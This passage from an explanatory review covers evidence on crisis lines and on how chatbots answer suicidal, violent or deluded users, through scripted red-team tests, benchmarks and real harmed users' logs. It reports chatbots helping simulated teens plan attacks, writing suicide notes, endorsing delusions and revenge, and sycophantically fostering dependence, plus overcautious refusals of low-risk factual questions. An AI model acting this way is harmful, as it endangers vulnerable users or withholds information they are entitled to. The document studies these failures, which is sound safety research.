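Callers who did not go most often said that the problem was not serious enough or that they could handle it themselves. Among suicidal callers who had not used a service, 41.2% mentioned money or insurance.

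Results look better for US veterans, who have their own health system and staff responsible for suicide prevention. Hoffberg and colleagues describe a study that linked 13,444 people referred by the Veterans Crisis Line to their medical files. Within a week, 91% of those who had used the health system before attended an in-person appointment, as did 71% of those who had not. These figures may be too high, because a new patient who never turned up might have had no medical file to link.

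A chatbot that gives someone a crisis number relies on them to take an even earlier step, contacting the line, which most people who see such a number while searching online do not do. *Is the 988 Lifeline Actually Working?* (Wise, 2026) reports that fewer than one in five people in crisis use 988, although some of the others may not know about it.

In an opinion article, *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, Miers and Yeh argue that pushing 988 at the first mention of distress can cause shame and stop people from talking. They point out that QPR builds trust before offering help. The 2025 interviews partly fit this argument, since engagement was related to later suicidal thoughts while receiving a mental health referral was not. However, those callers had already reached a counsellor, so the result does not mean that chatbots should hold back the number.

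### Deaths after the launch of 988

Death counts don't depend on what callers or monitors say. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital used earlier death records to predict how many Americans aged 15 to 34 would have died by suicide if the 988 lifeline had not launched. Between July 2022 and December 2024, 35,529 people in this age group died by suicide, 4,372 (11%) fewer than the 39,901 predicted, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *988 lifeline tied to 11% drop in youth suicide deaths*.

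In the ten states where answered calls had increased most, deaths were 18.2% lower than predicted. But they were also about 10.6% lower in the ten states that used 988 least, as HealthDay's *988 Hotline Leads to Fewer Suicides Among Young People, Study Finds* (2026) reports. If something else reduced suicides nationwide, only the gap of 7.6 percentage points would be related to greater use of 988. That gap could understate the benefit, because people in the low-use states could call the line too.

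The researchers also found that deaths fell less among people over 65, who are less likely to use the line, and that England, which had no comparable service, saw no similar drop (Fortune, 2026). These comparisons make it more plausible that 988 saved lives, but US suicide rates were falling in general, and the researchers assumed in their predictions that earlier trends would have continued. The launch also brought extra funding, so even a real effect could not be credited to the conversations alone.

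Use of the line is still growing, with 15% more calls, texts and chats in March 2026 than a year earlier, according to KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026).

### Who calls, and who drops out of the studies

Hoffberg and colleagues reviewed 33 studies published between 1990 and May 2018, only two of which were randomised trials. One was the ASIST trial, and the other involved relatives and friends who had called because they were worried about a suicidal man. The reviewers judged that 80% of the studies had a high risk of bias.

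Follow-up studies of crisis lines often miss the callers at highest risk. In the 2003–04 study, only 35% of suicidal callers took part in the follow-up, and they had been at lower risk than the rest. In the 2025 study, counsellors did not invite anyone who needed emergency services. A Chinese study, *Risk factors for subsequent suicidal acts among 12–25-year-old high-risk callers*, had better follow-up but the same problem. Researchers reached 1,656 of 2,000 young callers during the following year, and 16.8% of those reached had carried out a suicidal act. The callers they could not reach had more often reported high suicidal intent, so the true share was probably higher.

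Comparing callers with the general population creates the opposite problem. In Hong Kong, older men who used a helpline had a suicide rate of 86.3 per 100,000, compared with 32.6 among older men in general. People at greater risk are more likely to call, so this difference does not mean that the helpline caused deaths. A higher suicide rate among people who confide in chatbots would be just as hard to interpret.

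People who call a crisis line have already decided to contact someone about their crisis. Someone who mentions suicide to a chatbot halfway through a conversation about work may not want help, and may respond differently to the same words.

Counsellors can also send emergency services, which a chatbot may be unable to do even if it copies everything a good counsellor says. Under Lifeline policy, counsellors should work with the caller where possible but send help without consent if there is no less intrusive way to save the caller's life, according to *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (2016). In a study of 491 calls from people at imminent risk, about three quarters of callers cooperated in keeping themselves safe, and counsellors sent help to most of the others without their agreement.

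## Scripted tests with simulated users at risk

Researchers who study chatbots can rarely observe conversations with people in real danger, as crisis-line researchers can, so many of them write the dangerous messages themselves and record the replies. These scripted tests measure only the chatbot's reply, not its effect on a person. But they are cheap and fast, researchers can repeat them when a company releases a new model, and they can cover situations that no trial could, such as a teenager planning a school shooting.

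### How a scripted test works

A tester invents a persona, a user with a situation and a harmful plan, and writes the prompts. The simplest tests send one question. Longer ones send a fixed series of messages regardless of the replies, so every chatbot gets the same messages, but the user may seem not to be listening. Other testers have a language model play the user. The model can react to each reply, but the conversation then differs from one chatbot to the next.

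Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal one time and an answer the next. Testers therefore repeat their prompts. If a chatbot gives a dangerous reply 5% of the time, ten runs have a 60% chance of missing it, while 100 runs have less than a 1% chance.

The last part of the test is a coding rule for how people or an LLM judge should label each reply. The rule can affect the result as much as the chatbot does. If a chatbot declines to name a target but explains how to find public maps, one rule might count the reply as a refusal and another as facilitation. To check an LLM judge, researchers have people label some of the same replies. They often report the agreement as Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect.

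### Ten chatbots and a boy planning an attack

The best-known test of violent plans comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) and the broadcaster CNN. In November and December 2025, researchers posed as 13-year-old boys on ten popular chatbots, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Their 18 scenarios included school attacks, assassinations and bombings, with nine set in the United States and nine in Ireland. Hart (2026), in *Chatbots encouraged 'teens' to plan shootings in study*, reports that the simulated boys first showed clear signs of mental distress, then asked about past violence, and finally about targets and weapons. ASIS reports that the researchers also planted clues to the boys' motives, such as racist or antisemitic remarks.

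CCDH published the results in March 2026 as *Killer Apps*. The chatbots helped the would-be attacker in about 75% of the 720 responses and discouraged him in about 12%. Perplexity helped in every response and Meta AI in 97%. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI usually refused, Claude in 68% of responses and My AI in 54%. A blog post, Collecting My Thoughts' *Summary of a report on 10 chatbots to assist in violent crimes*, reproduces CCDH's key findings.

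Claude also discouraged the attacker in 76% of its responses. If each of the ten chatbots gave 72 of the 720 responses, Claude gave about 55 of the roughly 86 that discouraged him, and the other nine together discouraged him in about 5% of theirs.

My AI refused more often than not, but CCDH found that only Claude reliably discouraged the simulated attacker, so refusals and discouragement need to be counted separately. Claude also often included crisis line details when it refused.

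Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters, was the only chatbot tested that explicitly encouraged violence. It did so in seven cases and also offered help with planning in six of them. On a single "help" score, these replies would count much the same as a list of shops, although they might affect an angry teenager quite differently.

Most of the companies replied that their products had changed. Meta told CNN it had made an unspecified fix. Microsoft said new safety features had improved Copilot's responses, and Google and OpenAI said they had introduced new models. Character.AI pointed to its disclaimers and said conversations with its characters are fictional. According to MobileSyrup, the versions CCDH tested included ChatGPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released newer models since, so the percentages describe the chatbots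 as they were in late 2025.

Gizmodo found the results striking but limited in scope and statistical rigour. With 72 responses per chatbot, the gap between Claude's refusal rate and My AI's could be due to chance, but the gap between Claude's and Perplexity's is too large for that.

The design also lacks a comparison with harmless users. If the researchers had also asked the same final questions while posing as, for example, a boy doing a school project, they could have seen whether the chatbots responded to the user's apparent intention or only to words such as "weapon". Some of the help was maps and places to buy weapons, which a search engine can also find. CCDH therefore measured how willing the chatbots were to help, but not how much easier they would have made an attack.

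The test was easy in one respect, because the boy gave plain warning signs before he asked for anything, and a real attacker might hide them. A chatbot that failed this test would probably do no better with someone more careful, but passing it is weaker evidence of safety.

Researchers have begun to test chatbots at an earlier stage, when the user has a grievance but no plan. *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?* (Jankowicz, 2026) introduces the Elevate benchmark, which the Christchurch Call Foundation used to test 11 chatbots for the risk of radicalising users. Governments and technology companies formed the Christchurch Call after a terrorist livestreamed the murder of 51 Muslim worshippers in New Zealand in 2019.

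### Questions about suicide, from harmless to dangerous

There are more tests on suicide. The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, led one of the most careful early ones, published in August 2025. Thirteen clinicians graded 30 questions from very low to very high risk. A request for statistics would fall near the bottom and a request for details of a method near the top. The researchers then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each question 100 times and recorded whether the chatbot answered directly.

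ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini never answered the questions with very high risk, and ChatGPT and Claude always answered those with very low risk. The chatbots did not reliably distinguish the levels of risk in between. ChatGPT and Claude answered some questions that the clinicians considered dangerous, while Gemini often declined to give even basic facts.

The study recorded only whether the chatbot answered, so a careful answer and a reckless one counted the same. It also used isolated questions, though its lead author, Ryan McBain, told Fortune (2025) that conversations which start out harmless "can evolve in various directions". The US National Institute of Mental Health, which does not sell a chatbot, funded the study. Anthropic said it would review the findings.

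CCDH published a more alarming test, *Fake Friend*, in the same month. Its researchers posed as 13-year-olds and asked ChatGPT about self-harm, suicide, eating disorders and drugs. They then repeated the prompts and classified more than half of 1,200 responses as harmful. Some replies gave crisis-line details, but in others ChatGPT wrote suicide notes for the invented child. According to PBS, OpenAI did not directly address the findings but said it was working on better ways to detect distress.

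A later CCDH comparison suggests that newer models are not always safer. Slides published by Better Internet for Kids (2026), an EU programme, report that 53% of GPT-5's responses contained harmful content, compared with 43% of GPT-4's. CCDH used only 120 prompts for each model, so the difference of 11 responses may be due to chance.

The other difference was far too large for that. GPT-5 encouraged the user to continue with a follow-up in 99% of responses, compared with 9% for GPT-4. Whether this is bad depends on what the chatbot offers. Crisis counsellors also try to keep people talking, but a chatbot that offers to expand on a harmful answer is offering more help with a harmful plan.

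The "harmful" label covers several subjects, so neither percentage measures how ChatGPT would respond to someone planning suicide. RAND avoided part of this problem by having clinicians judge which questions a chatbot should answer.

### Benchmarks that grade the whole reply

Refusing to describe a suicide method is only part of a good response. Newer suicide benchmarks, which are standard tests that researchers can apply to many models, also measure whether the chatbot notices the danger and connects the person with help.

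VERA-MH (Validation of Ethical and Responsible AI in Mental Health) is an open-source example. A language model plays users with different backgrounds and levels of risk, and an LLM judge scores the chatbot's side of each conversation against a guide written with clinicians. In a validation study, clinicians used the same guide to rate simulated conversations, and the judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another. This is good evidence that the judge can score conversations in place of a clinician, but nobody has tested whether people who talk to high-scoring chatbots are less likely to attempt suicide.

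*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's messages. Each conversation has its own list of about ten things a good final reply should do, with a weight for each. If a list had three items weighted 20, 10 and 5, a reply that met the first and third would score 25 out of 35, or 71%.

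The median model got that score. The best model scored 88%. Reference answers written by clinicians scored 99%, but the clinicians could see the list when they wrote them. The average combines very different scores on different parts of the task.

| Part of the reply | Median model | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Does not moralise | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Contains nothing harmful | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Shows compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
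| Recognises the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Gives practical routes to help | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Calms the situation | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.3% | 84.6% |

The models were better at avoiding bad behaviour than at doing something useful. The disclaimer row deserves little weight, because the drafting software put a disclaimer item on every list and the clinicians often disagreed about it. Scores barely changed with how close the user was to acting, ranging from 70% for users planning harm to 72% for those already acting on a plan.

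In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it missed at least one step towards help that the clinicians had asked for. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) appears to describe this research in TIME. Its summary says that chatbots "frequently fail to refer users to resources". If the research is DistressBench, that is an overstatement, because Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the conversations with a missing step and found that 94.5% offered some route to human help. More often, the advice was incomplete or generic, or the chatbot had given it earlier and left it out of the last reply.

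The clinicians' lists are also open to doubt. Rein and colleagues showed 22 of the models one of their own replies that had missed an item on a list and another reply that included it, without saying which was which or what the item was. The models usually preferred their own reply. For most of these items, they could identify the reply that included the item once the researchers told them what it was. When the missing item was a route to help, 39% of the models' explanations explicitly defended leaving it out. A model's opinion of its own work is not strong evidence, but the clinicians' lists have not been tested against outcomes for people.

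Longer replies also scored higher, since they have room for more of the items. The top-ranked model, Muse Spark 1.2, typically wrote 747 words, compared with 320 for the typical model. When Rein and colleagues adjusted for length, Muse Spark 1.2 fell from first place to seventh. The adjustment may penalize long replies too much, because a safety plan takes space, but a person in crisis may not read 747 words.

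### Companies that test their rivals

Several of these benchmarks come from companies with something to gain from the results. Spring Health, which led the development of VERA-MH, sells mental health care through employers. Its *VERA-MH Findings Highlight Gaps in How AI Chatbots Respond to Suicidal Ideation* presents such standards as a way for employers and health plans to make informed decisions. Rosebud, which makes an AI journaling app, announced its own self-harm benchmark in *Introducing CARE*. Both companies benefit if customers conclude that general assistants are unsafe for people in distress.

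Scale AI, which made DistressBench, sells data and testing to AI developers. Meta bought 49% of the company in 2025. Muse Spark is a Meta model, but so is Llama 4 Maverick, which came last. Rein and colleagues also repeated the scoring with a completely different panel of LLM judges and got almost the same ranking.

Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes a benchmark from another company, mpathic, with 300 role plays designed by 50 clinicians. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall score, while GPT-5.2 was the most consistent at avoiding harmful responses. The models handled explicit statements about suicide better than less clear ones. This is worrying because the crisis-line interviews suggested that some people at risk never mention suicide openly.

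A result can still be right when the company behind it has a commercial interest, and these companies can afford to hire clinicians. The useful safeguard is that outsiders can repeat the test. VERA-MH's code is public, and Rein and colleagues are releasing half of their conversations along with the scoring software. There is also some independent agreement between the two groups. Rein and colleagues note that VERA-MH's developers, using different conversations and a different judge, also found that models recognise a crisis better than they act on it.

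### When the user turns down help

Most of these tests end soon after the chatbot offers a referral. Real people often decline referrals, so Nepal and colleagues tested what chatbots do after a user declines one. In September 2026, they ran 2,550 scripted conversations, 150 with each of 17 chatbots from eight companies.

The invented user began with one of 15 statements, which ranged from a passive wish to be dead to an intention to act that day. When the chatbot first recommended outside help, the user replied, "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you." The user refused each further recommendation, up to ten times. The user then asked to change the subject and sent ten lines about medieval history.

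All 2,550 conversations included a referral, and in 99.7% it came in the first reply. Almost all first referrals named a specific service, and 73% of first replies also included a question about the user's safety. A test that stopped there would have shown little difference between the chatbots, and all of them would have done what California now requires of companion chatbots.

The chatbots differed widely in how long they kept recommending outside help after the simulated user first refused it. Nepal and colleagues defined persistence as the number of refusals after which the chatbot was still recommending outside help. It averaged 0.01 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 9.94 for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped recommending it after one refusal in at least half of their conversations, while 27% of all conversations still contained a referral after the tenth. A company's most advanced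 models were not reliably more or less persistent than its cheaper ones.

The table shows seven of the chatbots. The two middle columns give the share of replies after a refusal that asked whether the user was safe or advised the user to move away from anything they could use to harm themselves.

| Chatbot | Still referring after ten refusals | Asked about safety | Advised distance from means | Referred again after the change of subject |
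|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3% | 2.0% | 3.8% | 99.3% |
| Grok 4.7 | 91.3% | 11.0% | 0.0% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.0% | 97.0% | 97.3% | 89.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 20.7% | 99.2% | 83.2% | 54.7% |
| ChatGPT default model | 0.0% | 98.4% | 66.1% | 34.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.0% | 83.5% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 28.9% | 76.0% |

Scoring chatbots only on whether they keep repeating a referral would be misleading. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating its referral but rarely asked whether the user was in danger. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always dropped the referral at once, but it asked about safety in every reply and brought up outside help again after the subject changed in 76% of conversations. GPT-5.6 Luna did more of these things than any other chatbot in the table.

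OpenAI later replaced that model. Nepal and colleagues compared five pairs of successive versions, and the newer one persisted less in every pair. Persistence fell by about half in the two OpenAI lines. It fell only slightly in the others because it was already low, near ten in the Gemini line and near zero in the two Claude lines. Nepal and colleagues could not tell why persistence fell. A company might have decided that repeating a phone number to someone who has refused it does no good, or the change might be a side effect of making models more agreeable.

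The severity of the user's statement mattered less than the choice of chatbot. On average, chatbots persisted with the referral through 3.0 refusals after a passive wish to be dead and 4.3 after a statement of intent. The difference was larger after the subject changed, when chatbots returned to the referral in 40% of conversations involving a passive wish and 68% of those involving intent.

Chatbots asked what was stopping the user from getting outside help in only 173 (2.0%) of the 8,818 replies that urged it after a refusal. In some other replies, they guessed at an obstacle and addressed it, for example by saying that a service was free and confidential. The 2.0% excludes these replies, so it somewhat understates how often chatbots addressed obstacles. But a guess does not help if the user's real worry is something else, such as the police coming.

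Chatbots that stopped referring users to other help sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support (a correlation of −0.80 across the 17 chatbots). This could make a user more dependent on the chatbot just as it stops mentioning other help. The measure of this behaviour is less reliable than the others. On a sample of 200 replies, the main LLM judge found the behaviour in 35%, while another judge found it in only 14.5% of those it could label. The persistence figures are more reliable because two judges agreed 98.6% of the time on whether a reply contained a referral.

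Nepal and colleagues say that nobody knows how persistent a chatbot should be. They find it hard to justify dropping the subject after one refusal, but they do not think repetition is enough. Experiments on everyday decisions suggest that people react badly when a chatbot gives them orders, so a tenth identical referral might drive someone away. The script could not test this because the simulated user never closed the app.

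### What a simulated user cannot show

A simulated user has no state of mind to change, so these tests cannot measure dissuasion. The trial of crisis-counsellor training also shows that experts' ratings may not reveal which replies work better. Rein and colleagues do not treat their score as a measure of the care a person receives, because it is only weakly related to clinicians' overall judgement.

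Scripted tests also don't measure how common a situation is. Suppose a chatbot fails in 90% of conversations with would-be attackers and 1% of conversations with suicidal users. If 1,000 attackers and a million suicidal users each have one conversation with it, it will fail in 900 conversations with attackers and 10,000 with suicidal users. Most of the failures would involve suicidal users, even though the failure rate is far higher for attackers. CCDH's figure of 75% is therefore not an estimate of how many attackers get help from chatbots, let alone how many attacks would not have happened without them.

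The chatbot tested may differ from the one people use. Nepal and colleagues sent their messages directly to the models through a programming interface and added no hidden instructions. A consumer app may add instructions, a memory of earlier conversations, and filters that block or replace some replies. These could make the app safer than the tested model, or less safe if they make the chatbot more agreeable. CCDH's violence test used accounts on the chatbot apps, which is closer to ordinary use. But companies can change an app at any time, so that kind of test is harder to repeat exactly.

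The users in these tests are artificial too. Nepal and colleagues' simulated user refused with the same ten sentences in the same order every time, whereas real people hesitate, explain themselves or change their minds. Nearly all of the longer DistressBench conversations contain only three prewritten user messages. Scores were lower in the longer conversations than in single exchanges (68.5% compared with 74.2%), but the longer ones may have been harder. Rein and colleagues tried to find out whether replies got worse from turn to turn but gave up because clinicians' ratings of individual turns agreed hardly more than expected by chance.

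They also collected 20 conversations of about 40 exchanges each, in which trained testers tried to make one Gemini model misbehave. The model misbehaved in 18 of the conversations, most often through sycophancy, and reinforced psychotic beliefs in ten. Since the testers were trying to cause failures, the result shows that long conversations can go wrong in these ways but not how often they do. Some researchers get closer to real use by replaying transcripts of actual conversations to a chatbot and labelling its next reply.

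### The cost of overreacting

A chatbot could get a perfect refusal score in CCDH's violence test by refusing every question about weapons, buildings or politicians, but it would then be useless to a novelist, a hunter or a student writing about an assassination. CCDH's violence test, DistressBench and the test by Nepal and colleagues cannot detect this excessive refusal because none of them included harmless users, but RAND's graded questions can. McBain suggested that Google had gone overboard, since Gemini often would not answer even factual questions about suicide that posed very little risk.

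Such caution can harm people as well as annoy them. Someone whose brother has just died by suicide may want to know how common suicide is, and may take a refusal and a crisis number as a sign that the subject is forbidden. Miers and Yeh's objection to pushing the 988 number too early also applies here. Some users may move to a chatbot with fewer safeguards. Researchers have not measured how often any of this happens, so it is easy to leave out of a safety score.

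Because harmful plans are rare, even a good detector will raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 conversations involve a harmful plan. A detector that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest will flag 95 conversations correctly and 1,998 incorrectly, so about 95% of its alarms will be false.

If the chatbot responds to an alarm by refusing to continue or calling the police, it will harm those 1,998 people, whereas a gentle question about how they are would take most of them only a few seconds to answer. This favours asking directly about safety first and taking stronger measures only if the answer is worrying.

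A badly aimed filter can react too strongly to some conversations and too weakly to others. One of the models that Rein and colleagues tested returned no text in 7.5% of conversations, including 34.2% of those in which the user was becoming more agitated but only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide. A test that counted only refusals would have recorded each empty reply as a success.

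## What chatbots said in real conversations that went wrong

Chat logs show what chatbots wrote to people in danger, which scripted tests with invented users cannot do. The logs are hard to get because few people want strangers to read these conversations. The first in-depth study of them, by Moore and colleagues, covers only 19 users.

### Nineteen users and 391,562 messages

All 19 people had reported being harmed. Many came from a support group called the Human Line Project, and some had already appeared in news stories about delusions. Their logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, but almost half of the messages are in two people's logs. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o, which OpenAI retired in February 2026, according to TechRepublic's *What Is Spiralism?*.

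Many of the conversations began harmlessly. One user asked for career advice and ended up planning a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. Another talked about physics, came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future, and decided to notify space agencies.

The researchers defined 28 codes for things a message might do, such as "the user expresses suicidal thoughts" or "the chatbot discourages violence". There were too many messages to label by hand, so an LLM judge applied the codes. To check the judge, seven team members labelled 560 messages, with three people reading each one. The judge agreed with the majority 77.9% of the time, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.566. The people did not agree with each other much better (0.613 on a similar measure), so some of the disagreement comes from codes that are hard to apply.

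The chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70% of their messages, but this figure includes messages that restated what the user had just said, which a good crisis counsellor also does. In 37.5% of their messages, the chatbots told users that they or their ideas had some grand importance, which is harder to defend.

### What followed a disclosure

The judge flagged 81 user messages as suicidal and 133 as violent. Two researchers read them all and kept 69 of the suicidal messages and 82 of the violent ones. They then looked at the three messages after each one, which were a chatbot reply, the user's answer and a second reply if the two took turns. A behaviour counted if it appeared in at least one of the three, so a chatbot still got credit if it ignored a suicidal message at first but urged safety in its next reply. A chatbot could also discourage harm in one reply and encourage it in the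 other, so the same case can count toward both percentages.

| Chatbot's behaviour within three messages | After a suicidal message | After a violent message |
|---|---|---|
| Validated the feelings behind it | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged harm | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or facilitated harm | 9.9% | 33.3% |

Discouragement was almost six times as common as encouragement after suicidal messages. After violent messages, encouragement was twice as common as discouragement.

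The paper gives the last figure in the table, for encouraging violence, as 33.3% in a chart caption but 17% in the main text. The researchers' later summary, which cites the published conference version, gives 33.3%. The 17% may be a slip, since the figure for discouraging violence also rounds to 17%. Even if it were correct, the chatbots would have encouraged violence about as often as they discouraged it, which is still far worse than their record on suicide.

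In one of these exchanges, a man who believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend wrote that he would find a way to kill the people there. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first, and said that if he still wanted revenge after that, he should take it with her beside him. The chatbot gave no practical help, but it treated both the delusion and the revenge as reasonable.

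A person can plan to harm both others and themselves. One participant came to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AIs and that its employees had to die. This participant died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

### How reliable the labels are

People checked the users' messages but left most of the chatbots' replies to the judge, which was much less reliable on some of the codes that matter most. Most human raters agreed with only three of ten messages that the judge had labelled as facilitating violence. The result was also three out of ten each for discouraging violence and facilitating self-harm, and seven out of ten for discouraging self-harm.

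The true figures for both encouraging and discouraging violence could therefore be much lower. But the ten messages came from anywhere in the logs, and the judge may be more accurate just after someone has made an explicit threat. Some of its mistakes were also about the kind of harm. When the chatbot begged a distressed user to hold on and put down a weapon, the judge labelled the message as discouraging violence against others, although the user seems to have been at risk of harming themselves.

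Counting labels over the whole logs would give a very different impression. The judge labeled 690 chatbot messages as discouraging violence and only 179 as facilitating it. Most of the 690 did not follow any of the 82 violent messages, because the code also covers replies to users who have not expressed a violent plan. The codebook's example of discouragement argues against violence but also feeds a delusion, since it praises the user's "mind built to bend time" before recommending mercy.

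The samples are also less varied than they look. Only three participants wrote five or more suicidal messages, and only two wrote five or more violent ones. The difference between how chatbots responded to suicidal and violent messages could partly reflect how a chatbot had come to talk with a couple of people.

### Replaying the conversations to newer models

A company can reasonably answer that it has since replaced the model in these logs. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the same conversations, using 589 stretches of up to 20 messages from the logs of 18 users. For each user message in a stretch, a model received the original conversation up to that point and wrote the next reply. The researchers scored each reply but did not add it to the conversation, so the model always continued from what the original chatbot had written, not from its own earlier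 replies.

An LLM judge, GPT-5.1, rated each reply from 0 to 10 for how clearly it showed a particular behaviour. A chatbot's score for that behaviour is the percentage of its rated replies that reached a set cutoff. For example, if a chatbot wrote ten replies in one stretch and six in another, and four of the 16 reached the cutoff for discouraging self-harm, its score would be 25%.

The researchers chose separate stretches for each behaviour. To test for facilitating violence, for example, they used 28 stretches in which the original chatbot had facilitated it. The table shows the results for some of the models.

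| Model | Discouraged self-harm | Facilitated self-harm | Discouraged violence | Facilitated violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original replies | 28.0% | 7.0% | 19.1% | 14.6% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 30.0% | 3.0% | 7.2% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 0.0% | 51.0% | 0.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.4% | 0.0% | 16.0% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.4% | 0.0% | 14.9% | 4.6% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4% | 7.0% | 20.6% | 14.9% |
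| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.7% | 0.0% | 3.6% | 1.8% |

Across self-harm and violence combined, GPT-5.4 discouraged harm in 63.2% of scored turns, compared with 25.0% for the original replies. Facilitation rates ranged from 0% for some versions of GPT-5.4 to 11.6% for Grok 4.20, nearly the same as the rate for the original replies (11.7%).

The test scores every turn in a stretch of conversation, including turns after the user has moved on to something else, when a warning might be out of place. A very good chatbot could therefore score well below 100%, and GPT-5.4's score of 63.2% does not mean that it failed more than a third of the people who disclosed a plan.

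Qwen3.5-9B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, almost never facilitated harm but also hardly ever discouraged it. A test that counted only dangerous replies would have ranked it among the safest. Larger and newer models were not always better. GPT-4o supported delusions more often than the older GPT-4 Turbo, and Claude Opus 4.7 was more likely to present itself as a friend or lover than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

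Another Qwen model, which wrote out its reasoning before it replied, often classified the conversation as creative writing or role play and therefore treated agreeing with the user as allowed. This may help explain some of the failures. Treating a conversation as fiction is risky because one of the users had started by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe that the chatbot was a sentient version of one of the characters.

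These results date from August 2026, and the AI companies have since released newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Opus 5.5. Nepal and colleagues tested those two with scripted users, but *DelusionEval* does not cover them.

### Why GPT-4o looked better the second time

GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, but it did better when it received the same conversations again. It facilitated harm in 6.7% of turns, compared with 11.7% for the originals. Its score for delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming to be sentient, was 50.3%, compared with 86.2% for the originals.

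Much of this is probably regression to the mean. An extreme result is usually partly due to luck, so the next result tends to be closer to the average. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful reply to 10% of messages of a certain kind. If researchers collect 100 messages that got harmful replies and send them to the chatbot again, about ten of the new replies will be harmful. The rate of harmful replies will seem to have fallen from 100% to 10%, although nobody has changed the chatbot.

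The researchers picked these stretches because the original chatbot behaved badly in them, and they say they expected the drop. For the same reason, comparing a new model with the original replies is misleading. The second run of GPT-4o is a fairer baseline, since both models answered under the same conditions. GPT-5.4 scored 15.6% for delusional behaviour, which is 70.6 points below the original replies but only 34.7 points below the second run of GPT-4o. About half of the apparent improvement remains on the fairer comparison.

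Selection has the opposite effect on scores for discouraging harm. The researchers picked those stretches because the original chatbot had discouraged harm in them, so luck alone would make a new model look worse. GPT-4o's score for discouraging violence did fall, from 19.1% to 7.2%. GPT-5.4 still discouraged harm far more often than the originals, so its improvement is probably real. Its score was 41.4 points higher than that of the second GPT-4o run (95% confidence interval 25.1 to 54.1). The evidence that GPT-5.4 facilitates harm less than GPT-4o is weaker, with a difference of 6.2 points (interval 0 to 15.2).

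Regression to the mean may not explain the whole change in GPT-4o. The users talked to it through an app that may have added instructions or memories of earlier conversations, which the replay left out. OpenAI also updated the model over time, so the test may have used a different version from the one the users had. Such changes can be large. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, 2026) reports that tests of one chatbot through the same programming interface, two months apart, gave opposite results. If the app's memory made GPT-4o more agreeable, *DelusionEval* understates how badly some chatbots behave in ordinary use.

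The test could also be too harsh, because a new model has to continue a conversation in which another chatbot has already declared its love or confirmed a conspiracy. If the new model had handled the conversation from the start, the conversation might never have reached that point.

### Longer conversations

Rein and colleagues could not establish whether chatbots' replies get worse as a conversation goes on. *DelusionEval* has better evidence because it added earlier messages from the same log and tested whether GPT-5.4's replies changed. GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of turns when given the usual context of up to 20 messages, and in 41.1% when given another 350 earlier messages.

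Part of the reason may be that a language model tends to imitate the text it has received, and a longer log contains more examples of a chatbot agreeing with the user. The researchers therefore adjusted for how often the earlier replies had shown the same behaviour. Each additional 100 messages was still associated with about four points more delusional behaviour from GPT-5.4 and about four points less discouragement of harm. There was no clear effect on how often it helped with a harmful plan.

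The rise from 30.0% to 41.1% may overstate the effect. The longer test included only conversations with 350 earlier messages to add, while the shorter test also included the rest. People who have already exchanged hundreds of messages with a chatbot may be more deeply deluded or write less clearly about suicide, which would make their messages harder to answer well regardless of how many earlier messages were included. Still, *SimAI* (2026) provides some support for the effect, as it also reports safety failures in prolonged conversations with simulated vulnerable users.

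Most conversations are shorter than this. The median in the 19 users' logs was 14 messages, though the longest had 5,067. After a message in which the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages at a similar point. Affection may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely to become affectionate. If affection does prolong conversations, and length weakens a chatbot's objections, then a chatbot that flirts could become less safe without mentioning harm, but nobody has tested that whole sequence.

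### Why harmed users' logs give neither a rate nor a cause

Chatbots encouraged a third of the people in these logs who told them about violent thoughts, but the rate among all people who do so could be close to that or far below it, because the logs came from a support group. If 1,000 people told a chatbot that they wanted to hurt someone, it might calm 990 of them and encourage the other ten, who later join a support group. Researchers who had logs only from that group would find a rate of 100%, when the true rate was 1%. Collecting more logs from the same group would not correct the error.

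Explicit talk of suicide or violence was rare even among the 19 users, appearing in 151 messages, or about one in 2,600. Moore called these exchanges "edge cases" but also "obviously concerning", according to Futurism.

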